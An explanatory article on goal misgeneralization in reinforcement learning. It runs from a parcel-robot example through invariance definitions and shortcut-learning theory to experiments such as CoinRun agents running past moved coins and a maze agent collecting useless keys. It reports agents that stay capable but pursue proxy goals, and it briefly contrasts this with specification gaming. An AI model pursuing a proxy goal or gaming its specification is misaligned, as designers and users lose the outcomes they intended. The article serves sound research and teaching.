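# Constant features and reward-correlated proxies in goal misgeneralization

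## Features that never vary and features that vary with reward

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal its designers rewarded. Researchers study it mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent playing the video game CoinRun kept running to the end of each level after the experimenters had moved the coin elsewhere.

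Explanations of goal misgeneralization usually start from something in training that was too regular. A feature of the training situations can be regular in two ways, which people often confuse. It may never change, in which case it carries no information about reward, or it may change with reward without being what the designers care about. The word "invariant" adds to the confusion because machine-learning researchers use it in at least three senses, and a feature can fit one sense but not the others.

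### A robot that delivers parcels

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment at each step and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

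Suppose a company trains a robot to deliver parcels inside office buildings. On each run, the robot starts in a corridor, drives through one door and puts its parcel down. The reward R is 1 if the parcel ends up in the mailroom and 0 otherwise. A room counts as the mailroom if it has a wall of pigeonholes, which the robot's camera can see through a glass panel in the door. Training takes place in two buildings, one with five doors on the corridor and one with ten. Both buildings have grey floors throughout. In both, the mailroom door is red and the other doors are white. Half the runs in each building happen in daylight and half under lamps.

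Each building represents a training environment, a single setting, level or data source that supplies training experience. The pigeonholes represent the intended cue, the feature that defines what the designer wants. The red door is a proxy, a feature other than the intended cue that varies with reward in training but may stop doing so afterwards. The grey floor is a constant feature, which has the same value throughout training. The lighting is a varying nuisance, which changes during training but is unrelated to reward.

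Now the company sends the robot to a third building, where the floor is green, the mailroom has a blue door, and the only red door leads to the boiler room. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) finds that the term is used for mismatches between several different kinds of data, and proposes naming the part of the interaction that changed. It lists five parts: the situations in which the agent starts, what it observes of them, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the surroundings respond, and how the reward is determined. A new building changes the starting situations, a smeared camera lens changes the observations, and a slippery floor changes how the surroundings respond to the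 robot's wheels. The reward rule is the same in the third building. If the company had decided to reward boiler-room deliveries instead, the robot's old habits would be out of date, which is a different problem.

### Lost skill and wrong goal

The robot could fail in the third building by stopping, circling or bumping into walls, because nothing in its training prepared it for a green floor. The literature also calls this loss of skill "capability misgeneralization". The robot would show goal misgeneralization if it instead drove smoothly down the corridor, steered around people, and left the parcel in the boiler room.

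In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a correct order that changed each episode, training alongside an expert bot that already followed that order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still, even though it could observe its past rewards. They therefore classify goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures, one that can be much worse than the others.

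The two founding papers define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when an agent earns low reward in the new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′ ≠ R. They define "appears to optimize" by comparing how likely a mixture of goal-directed agents would be to produce the agent's observed path with how likely a mixture of unoptimized policies would be to produce it. If the first probability is higher on average and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. So if the blue door had a knob that the robot's arm could not turn, a purposeful trip to the boiler room would meet the first definition but not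 the second.

Distinguishing lost skill from a wrong goal matters partly because remedies for lost skill can make a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving the world model should reduce incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement lets the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, training the robot to drive better on green floors may cause it to deliver more parcels to the boiler room.

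Goal misgeneralization also differs from setting the wrong reward. If the company had rewarded the robot for passing through red doors, the boiler-room deliveries would have earned that reward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls that specification gaming and reserves goal misgeneralization for an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces undesired behaviour in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. The robot's reward was correct on every run, but it was consistent with more than one goal.

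### The four features in symbols

Early in training the robot picks doors roughly at random, so consider a random choice in the five-door building. Let P be 1 if the chosen door is red and 0 if it is white, and let M be 1 if the room has pigeonholes and 0 if not. Let L be 1 in daylight and 0 under lamps, and let C be the floor colour, coded as a number c.

Since C equals c on every run, its variance is zero:

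Var(C) = E[(C − c)²] = 0.

Its covariance with reward, which measures how far the two move together, is zero as well, because one of the two factors vanishes every time:

Cov(C, R) = E[(C − c)(R − E[R])] = 0.

Mutual information is a broader measure. It captures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relation between them. It can never exceed the uncertainty (the entropy, H) of either quantity alone, and a constant has none:

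0 ≤ I(C; R) ≤ H(C) = 0.

All of this holds for any R. Whatever behaviour the company had rewarded, the grey floor would have carried no information about it.

The red door, by contrast, matches the reward on every training run (P = R), so the covariance equals the variance of the reward. With one door in five rewarded, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The mutual information is about 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the reward. A proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. If one mailroom door in twenty had been repainted another color, the covariance would be smaller but still positive.

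The figures for the pigeonholes are again 0.16 and 0.72 bits. M and P have identical values throughout the training runs, so no statistic computed from those runs can tell them apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level like this "proxy non-distinguishing", meaning that every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Such levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy, however many of them the agent plays.

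These covariances apply to the early phase, when the robot acts randomly. Once it heads for the red door every time, P and R both equal 1 on every run, so their covariance over the robot's own experience drops to zero. The robot has to learn from runs on which it still tries other doors.

Lighting has a variance of 0.25 and, like floor colour, zero covariance and zero mutual information with reward. The robot has made deliveries in daylight and under lamps, and the same door gave reward in both, so a policy that went elsewhere at night would have lost reward. The training data therefore contain evidence that lighting does not matter, but none about whether floor colour matters, because every run took place on the same colour.

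Whether something counts as constant also depends on the unit of description. "This door is red" is true of some doors and not others, but "the mailroom has a red door" is true in every training building, and this fixed pairing makes door colour a proxy.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

Arjovsky (2021) points out in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that a precise definition of invariance must specify what stays the same and across what. Three such definitions are in common use.

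In the simplest case, the feature's value never changes. In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) use invariants to recognize images unlike those in a training set. They define an invariant as a function g of an image's features that equals zero on every training image but could take other values elsewhere. If all the training images show white shapes on a black background, colour and background are invariants, and a new image that breaks either one is out of distribution. The grey floor is an invariant of this kind. A detector built on it would flag the third building as out of distribution, but it could not determine what the robot should do there.

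The second meaning is that a feature's values occur in the same proportions in every environment, even if they vary from case to case. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) calls this marginal invariance. Lighting has this property because it is split half and half in both buildings, and the floor has it trivially. The red door does not, because a fifth of the doors are red in one building and a tenth in the other.

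The third meaning, called predictive invariance here, matters most in learning theory. A feature is predictively invariant when its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, although the feature itself may vary. In symbols, the expected reward given the feature's value, E[R | feature = value], does not depend on the environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training method of the same name that uses this meaning. *MOTIF* (2026), a method for predicting the properties of materials, also uses it, labeling a feature invariant when a statistical test finds no clear break in its linear relation to the target across groups of materials.

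| Feature | Value never changes | Same distribution in both buildings | Same relation to reward in both buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey floor (constant feature) | yes | yes | no: average reward is 1/5 in one building, 1/10 in the other |
| Lighting (varying nuisance) | no | yes | no, for the same reason |
| Red door (proxy) | no | no | yes, but not in the third building |
| Pigeonholes (intended cue) | no | no | yes, and in the third building too |

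The floor and the pigeonholes have opposite entries in every column, so a method that looks for the wrong kind of invariance can discard the right feature. Arjovsky describes a case where the true cause of an outcome has a different average in each environment. A method that requires identical distributions across environments then has to use a representation that never varies, which predicts nothing. Such a method would discard the pigeonholes in the robot's buildings and keep the floor.

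Two entries in the last column could mislead. The floor fails only because the buildings have different numbers of doors. If each had five, the average reward on grey floors would be 1/5 in both, and the floor would pass despite being useless. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a prediction from no features at all is invariant but weak. The red door passes only because it happened to stay linked to the reward in both training buildings.

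### What the training data leave open

In the red door case, we can at least name two goals that the training data don't distinguish. "Go through the red door" and "go to the pigeonholes" both earn full reward in training, but they conflict in the third building.

Training determines far less about what the policy does on a green floor, because it constrains π(action | situation, C) only where C is grey. One policy might ignore the floor and carry on as before. Another might stop on green, and a third might go to the boiler room on green floors and the mailroom on grey ones. All three earn the same training reward.

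Shah and colleagues describe the general situation as two settings of a network's parameters that both score well in training but behave differently at test. Training may produce either one, depending on random effects, such as the network's starting values, and on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution among several that fit the data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) investigates the same dependence on arbitrary training choices. These choices can barely change ordinary test error while sharply increasing error on a slightly shifted distribution.

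In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents' choices were largely predictable even where the training objective did not constrain them. They trained 108 agents in small mazes that each held a single object of a set colour and shape, such as a red cross, and rewarded them for reaching it. They then put two objects in the maze, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which one each agent reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted on some of the pairings. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairings. Shape tended to matter more than colour.

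During training, those mazes always contained one object, and adding a second did not make the agents' choices erratic. But the agents' preferences were for colours and shapes, which had marked the reward's location during training. A grey floor does not mark any location, so the result does not settle whether a feature of that kind can affect what an agent pursues.

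## Why training settles on a cue that varies with reward

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error. Using a cue that varies with reward can reduce that error, whether or not the designer cares about the cue. The cue's influence on the trained model depends on how often it agrees with the reward and how strongly it appears in the input. A classifier with only two weights can show both effects.

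### Two cues that always agree

Suppose each training example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers that the classifier can read. The intended cue G equals y. The proxy P equals 3y, so it gives the same answer as G on every example but on a scale three times larger. In a photograph, G might be a small object and P a large background. The classifier computes

f = w_G·G + w_P·P

and predicts the sign of f. Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent then moves each weight in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of error. Here the loss is e^(−yf), which is large when f has the wrong sign and approaches zero as f becomes confidently right. With step size η, each step changes the weights by

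Δw_G = η·e^(−yf)·yG = η·e^(−yf)

Δw_P = η·e^(−yf)·yP = 3η·e^(−yf).

Each update changes w_P three times as much as w_G, so w_P = 3w_G throughout training. If η is 0.01, w_G is 0.01 and w_P is 0.03 after one step.

The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, so the scale of P increases its contribution to the output a second time. G contributes w_G·y, while P contributes 3w_G × 3y = 9w_G·y. The proxy therefore contributes nine times as much to the output as the intended cue, although both carry the same information about the label.

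After a distribution shift, the classifier might receive an input with G = +1 and P = −3. Its output is w_G − 9w_G = −8w_G, which is negative, so its decision matches P. Longer training, or any number of extra examples on which the cues agree, would increase the output's magnitude but leave the ratio of P's contribution to G's at nine to one.

This solution also has the shortest weight vector. The classifier can reach yf = 1 on every example with the weights (0.1, 0.3), a vector of length about 0.32, whereas using G alone would take a weight of 1. On losses of this kind, gradient descent tends in the long run towards the direction of the shortest weight vector that classifies every example with a given margin. Researchers call the result the max-margin classifier.

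### A few examples on which they conflict

Suppose a small share q of the training examples have G = y and P = −3y. For the parcel robot, these would be runs in which the mailroom door was white and some other door was red. Let g be G's contribution to yf, and let b be P's contribution on the examples where the cues agree. Then yf is g + b on those examples and g − b on the conflicting ones.

Every example pushes g upwards, because G is always right. The agreeing examples push b up with a force proportional to (1 − q)·e^(−(g+b)), and the conflicting ones push it down with a force proportional to q·e^(−(g−b)). The two forces balance when

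b = ½ ln((1 − q)/q).

The contribution of the proxy, P, is therefore capped, while that of the intended cue, G, keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time. As a result, P's share of the output shrinks towards zero. The max-margin solution moves from (0.1, 0.3) to (1, 0) as soon as q is above zero.

Getting there can take an extremely long time. The table gives the times for the example above, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

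| Share of conflicting examples | Ceiling on P's contribution | Time until G outweighs P | Time until P contributes a tenth as much as G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.47 | about 8 | about 5.7 million |
| 1% | 2.30 | about 44 | about 48 billion |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | about 480 | about 16 quadrillion |
| none | no ceiling | never | never |

With 5% conflicting examples, G takes over quickly, after about 760 steps. But as the classifier gets more examples right, the loss shrinks, and so do the updates that would remove its remaining dependence on P. That dependence can still cause errors if P is stronger after training. For example, if P contributes half as much as G, the classifier gets conflicting examples right at P's training strength but gets them wrong once P is more than twice as strong.

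### Geometric and statistical skew

The general theory behind this example comes from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021). Earlier explanations of why classifiers use unreliable cues mostly assumed either that the intended cue only partly predicts the label, so the proxy adds information, or that the proxy is simpler to learn. The paper studies tasks where neither is true. The intended cue fully determines the label and a simple linear rule can extract it, while the proxy is sometimes wrong. Classifiers still relied on the proxy, for two reasons.

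One reason is statistical skew, meaning that the proxy agrees with the intended cue in more training examples than it conflicts with it. Early in training every example has about the same loss, so the average update raises the proxy's weight in proportion to the share of agreeing examples minus the share of conflicting ones. Later updates could undo this, but they are tiny by then. For linear classifiers, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the proxy's contribution to the intended cue's falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, scaled by a factor that grows with the proxy's reliability in training.

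They also isolated the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a proxy that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although duplication adds no new information about any image, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable when the proxy's strength and its relation to the label changed. This held for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

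Geometric skew does not go away with unlimited training. Real images differ in difficulty, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger collection of them. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that separates all the training images by the intended cue alone, and w_min the shortest that separates just the conflicting ones. Since the conflicting group is small, w_min is shorter. The classifier can then keep its total weight vector shorter by using the proxy for the majority and adding modest weights on the intended cue for the rest. When the proxy takes the values ±1, its weight in the max-margin classifier is at most ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1. In the two-cue example, every input is equally easy to classify by G, so the two lengths are equal, this limit is zero, and there is no geometric skew.

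In these easy tasks, a linear classifier that faces neither skew does not rely on the proxy. The result is strong but applies to a narrow setting, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect other mechanisms in harder tasks and deep networks.

### Predictive cues and available cues

In the two-cue example, training favored P because of its scale, which is unrelated to how well it predicts. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish predictivity from availability. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the training label, and availability is how easily the model can extract the cue from its input and use it.

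To vary predictivity and availability independently, they generated data from two hidden quantities, a core cue and a shortcut cue. Each cue's predictivity was the probability that its sign matched the label. They raised a cue's availability by amplifying it, or lowered it by passing it through layers of a random network that the model would have to undo. They then compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier, because it is rational to make some use of a second noisy cue. Given enough amplification, networks relied more on a less predictive shortcut than on a more predictive core cue. In one setting where this happened, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, but the shortcut was 64 times stronger. Adding layers to the trained network increased its bias toward the shortcut.

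Images gave the same result. A standard image network had to classify pictures containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one of the cues. When the shortcut shape covered more pixels than the other, the network relied on it too much, even when it was the less predictive of the two. In photographs of birds, the background influenced the network more than its predictivity justified. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, made the network better at recognizing birds on misleading backgrounds.

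Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased and that a clear bias appeared only after they added a hidden layer of nonlinear units, which seems to contradict the two-cue example. The results probably differ because their cues were noisy and often disagreed, which gave a linear model plenty of conflicting examples from which to find the right weights. The classifier in the two-cue example starts with no such examples, so the outcome depends only on the scale of the cues. The two-cue example therefore shows how a bias can arise when the data don't determine which cue to use, but it understates the problem in deep networks, which stay biased even when the data contain evidence against the proxy.

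*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, where the label depends on whether two of the network's inputs match. Neither of these inputs predicts the label by itself. A third input, the proxy, agrees with the label on most examples and is much simpler to use. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network's weights on the proxy grow first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples with a comfortable margin, the updates weaken and the intended rule stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the proxy agrees with the label and 0% where it does not, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the intended rule without the proxy.

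That proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule but retains the proxy, with separate groups of units handling each. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a similar sequence with coloured digits, where a network learns the colour early and digit shape dominates only later. Random noise in the data can keep the colour dominant.

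More training does not always fix the problem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, split a network's output into components that it learns at different speeds. The error in a component decays as e^(−ηλt), so the network learns components with larger λ faster. In their linear model, components tied to large clusters of similar examples have large λ, and these include the proxy's components when most of the data share the proxy. These components also keep a larger influence on the output after training has converged, because examples within a cluster vary. When Lim and colleagues made that variation very small, the boundary between classes no longer depended on how many examples each cluster held. This fits the two-cue example, where G eventually outweighs the proxy and all examples of a kind are identical, which is rare in real data.

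A proxy can also influence a model without causing any mistakes. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows this with a classifier trained on two cues of equal scale. If the intended cue is always right, training gives the proxy some positive weight, but a penalty on large weights keeps that weight below the intended cue's, and the classifier makes no errors anywhere. If the intended cue is noisy, the classifier switches to the proxy once the proxy is more reliable in training. In one setting, the intended cue is right 77.5% of the time and the proxy 90%. The resulting classifier has an error rate of 65% on a test population where the proxy is usually wrong. On another population, where the proxy is right 85% of the time, the same classifier has an error rate of 15%, compared with 22.5% if it used the intended cue. A model's dependence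 on a proxy therefore does not by itself predict failure.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour can come to depend on the proxy instead of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The rewarded object was both yellow and a line on every run, and its position gave no further clue. When they then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). This was goal misgeneralization, with colour as the proxy, if the designer wanted lines, but correct generalization if the designer wanted yellow things. The training would have been the same in either case.

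The obvious explanation is that such agents find colour easier to use than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test this. They first noticed that lines disappeared about half the time when images were shrunk for the agent, while gems disappeared only about a fifth of the time, and that the two yellows differed slightly. They then built a simpler maze without these differences and trained 100 agents with different random seeds. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

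The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents chose the line. This makes more sense as a result of how the agents receive images than as a preference for colour over shape. An image consists of red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and both earn full reward. To an agent that learned to use the green channel, a green line looks like the goal. When the researchers removed the background textures and offered a red line against a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

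The agents' channel preferences explained only part of their behaviour. In a regression, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in its preference between the red line and the yellow gem. The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Only one of these agents was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of channel is arbitrary, so a preference found in one trained agent may disappear on retraining.

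Even the tendency towards shape in Brown and Young's mazes depended on the particular object. An agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, while one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the least influential feature. A person looking at these mazes would struggle to guess which cue is most available to an agent, because availability depends on the image encoding, the surroundings and the network.

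It also depends on what the agent learned earlier. Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red and left the new shape with much less influence than it would otherwise have gained. Their model of this process resembles the two-cue classifier. It adds up the values an agent gives to an object's features, and each training update is proportional to

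(1 − τv)·σ(v)·(1 − σ(v)),

where v is the total value of the rewarded object, τ is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function that turns v into a probability. As v approaches 1/τ, the updates vanish. A familiar colour that already gives the object a high value therefore leaves little for a new shape to gain. With 57 fitted constants shared across 298 agents, the model predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer about 88% of the time. A version that ignored everything except the last training stage managed 77%.

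### Keys and chests

Training can settle on a proxy even when the proxy matches the intended goal imperfectly. In another maze task by Langosco and colleagues, the agent could pick up keys and use each one to open a chest. It earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. The detour earned no extra reward and delayed the reward the agent could get. Sometimes the agent turned to the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

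Collecting keys was a good policy in training because keys were scarce, so nearly every key soon led to a reward. Key collection is also denser than chest opening, so it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. Each opened chest uses up a key, which means an agent can never have opened more chests than it has collected keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest this density as one reason the agent learned the proxy. Keys predicted reward in training but never earned it themselves, and they stopped predicting it once chests were the scarce item.

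This case differs from the yellow line, where two descriptions fitted the same object, because a key is a means to the intended goal. The agent's behaviour suggests that it had come to value keys even when they were no longer useful, although the experiment cannot distinguish a lasting attachment to keys from a habit of visiting keys first that had always led to reward.

### Two necessary conditions

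Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization can occur:

1. The training environments must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. There must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new setting.

Goal misgeneralization requires varied training environments and a proxy that correlates with reward in training but not in the new setting. Without the variety, the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and fails when anything changes, which is a loss of skill. The proxy is necessary because an agent that earns high reward in training must be pursuing something that correlates with reward there. If that correlation held in the new setting, the agent would do well there too.

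An agent could satisfy both conditions and still learn the intended goal. Most realistic tasks satisfy them, because useful skills need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Whether an agent adopts a particular proxy depends mostly on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because they are denser, as the keys were. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about food and love. The formula for the two-cue classifier defines "easier to learn" in one simple case, but no comparable formula ranks the possible goals of a large agent before it is trained.

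The conditions don't specify how much conflicting experience an agent needs. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly answers this for reinforcement learning. Suppose pursuing the proxy reduces reward on a share α of the training levels, and the agent's total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, then the proxy policy meets the stopping criterion. For example, if one level in a hundred is of this kind, an agent that scores within 0.01 of the best average may have learned nothing about the intended goal.

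In the two-cue classifier, by contrast, any nonzero share of conflicting examples was eventually enough to force a correction, because the loss on a misclassified example grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident. An agent that ignores the intended goal on a rare level loses at most the reward available on that level. The theorem shows only that a proxy policy can be nearly optimal, not whether training will find that policy or a better one.

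## How fixing part of an environment creates a proxy

The grey floor and the red door in the parcel robot's buildings were unrelated. In many environments, however, one design choice creates both a constant feature and a proxy. If a designer puts the goal in the same place in every level, the goal's location is constant and carries no information about reward. But the agent's own position changes, and the agent earns reward exactly when it is at the usual place, so its position becomes a proxy.

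### A constant location and a changing position

Suppose a mouse searches mazes of 100 open squares for cheese. Each step earns a reward r of 1 if it takes the mouse to the cheese and 0 otherwise. Let L be the cheese's location and x the mouse's position, so r = 1 exactly when x = L.

If the cheese is in the top right corner of every maze, L is a constant feature like the grey floor, with zero variance and zero mutual information with reward. Let Z be 1 when the mouse is in that corner and 0 otherwise. Since L is always the corner,

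Z = r on every step in every maze.

Suppose an untrained mouse wanders evenly, so that 1% of its steps end in the corner. The covariance of Z and r is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which equals the variance of the reward. Their mutual information is about 0.08 bits, the full entropy of the reward.

If the designer had put the cheese in a random square each time, Z would not help predict reward. A step into the corner would earn reward one time in 100, the same as a step into any other square, so the covariance would be zero. Predicting reward would require comparing x with L, but x is enough when L is fixed.

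Whether a feature is constant therefore depends on the scale. In the table, an episode is one attempt at one maze.

| Feature | Within an episode | Across training mazes | If the cheese moves after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the cheese | constant | constant | varies between mazes |
| Wall layout | constant | varies | varies |
| "The mouse is in the corner" | changes and matches reward | same match in every maze | no longer matches reward |
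| "The mouse is at the cheese" | changes and matches reward | same match in every maze | still matches reward |

The last two rows differ only in the final column, so the training data give no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner. Going to the corner may also be easier to learn, because the policy does not have to find the cheese in the image.

Moving the goal around removes this proxy but can leave others. The yellow line in the previous section moved from maze to maze but always looked the same, so its colour and shape both still matched the goal.

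### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. The terrain differed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

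When the coin was then moved to random reachable places, the agent still handled the terrain well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had learned robust skills from training on varied terrain, but because the coin's position had been fixed, "move right" described the training task as well as "get the coin" did.

This failure is hard to measure because an agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand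 wall with the coin in view behind it.

The original definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, does not formally specify what counts as low. In CoinRun, a score of 59% is informative only when compared with the 55.50% that an agent can get without looking for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary method that used images from the new levels, without any rewards, to build two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose one and the agent trained on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The person's choice supplied one bit of information missing from the original training levels.

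### Randomizing 2% of the levels

A designer can also supply that information by moving the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin at test time, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further.

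This effect is strong for such a small change. With 2% of coins moved, reaching the end of the level still coincides with reaching the coin in at least 98% of levels. An agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of the reward, but training was evidently precise enough to correct for that.

Their comparison also suggests that the coin had some influence even on the agent trained only on fixed coins. That agent missed the coin less often than the researchers estimated an agent would if the coin were invisible. So "ignores the coin" describes the agent's usual behaviour but probably overstates how completely the proxy had replaced the intended cue.

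### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. The standard game puts the cheese in a random place, but they put it in the top right corner of every training maze, while the walls still varied. When they tested the trained agent with the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Larger regions improved performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

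The 100-square example suggests why. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 16 squares around the corner. For the wandering mouse, a step into that region earns reward one time in 16, while a step anywhere else never does. Location therefore still helps the mouse find the cheese, even though it no longer identifies the exact square. An agent can learn to go to the region first and then search for the cheese, and it is never penalized for this in training because the cheese is always in that region.

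Placing a few coins anywhere in CoinRun helped a lot, while many small changes to the cheese's position helped less. The games differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that the amount of variation matters less than whether it includes cases where following the proxy reduces reward. When the cheese is two squares from the corner, for example, a mouse that heads for the corner loses very little reward.

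### Through the wall

The CoinRun agent could have learned to move right, or it could have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, since the coin was always beside that wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between these possibilities.

The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. During training, the critic's estimates helped determine which of the actor's choices to reinforce. After training, the actor chose actions without the critic.

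The researchers first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been.

The critic had learned to value being at the wall, but the actor had learned to move right as its proxy. The actor kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. If it had shared the critic's preference, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

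This difference comes from another constant feature. Nothing could pass through the end wall in training, so an agent that kept moving right always ended up beside it. The two proxies led to the same behaviour until the researchers changed the wall.

The result also suggests that improving the critic may not fix goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues note that an actor could learn the wrong goal even from a critic that had learned the true value of every situation. A researcher who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

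### A fixed starting point

Fixing the agent's starting point can also create a proxy. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. Each agent had to collect the key before going to the door. It always started near the key, so once it had learned the efficient route, it always had the key by the time it neared the door. It could then use its location to tell whether it had the key, and stop keeping track of the key itself. This habit failed when the agent started near the door instead.

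Here the agent's own behaviour strengthens the proxy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated the effect for a seven-position version of the corridor. An agent that chooses the best action half the time has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the last position, compared with 99.9% for an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time. As the agent improves, it meets fewer cases that would show why the key matters. Suau and colleagues call this "policy confounding".

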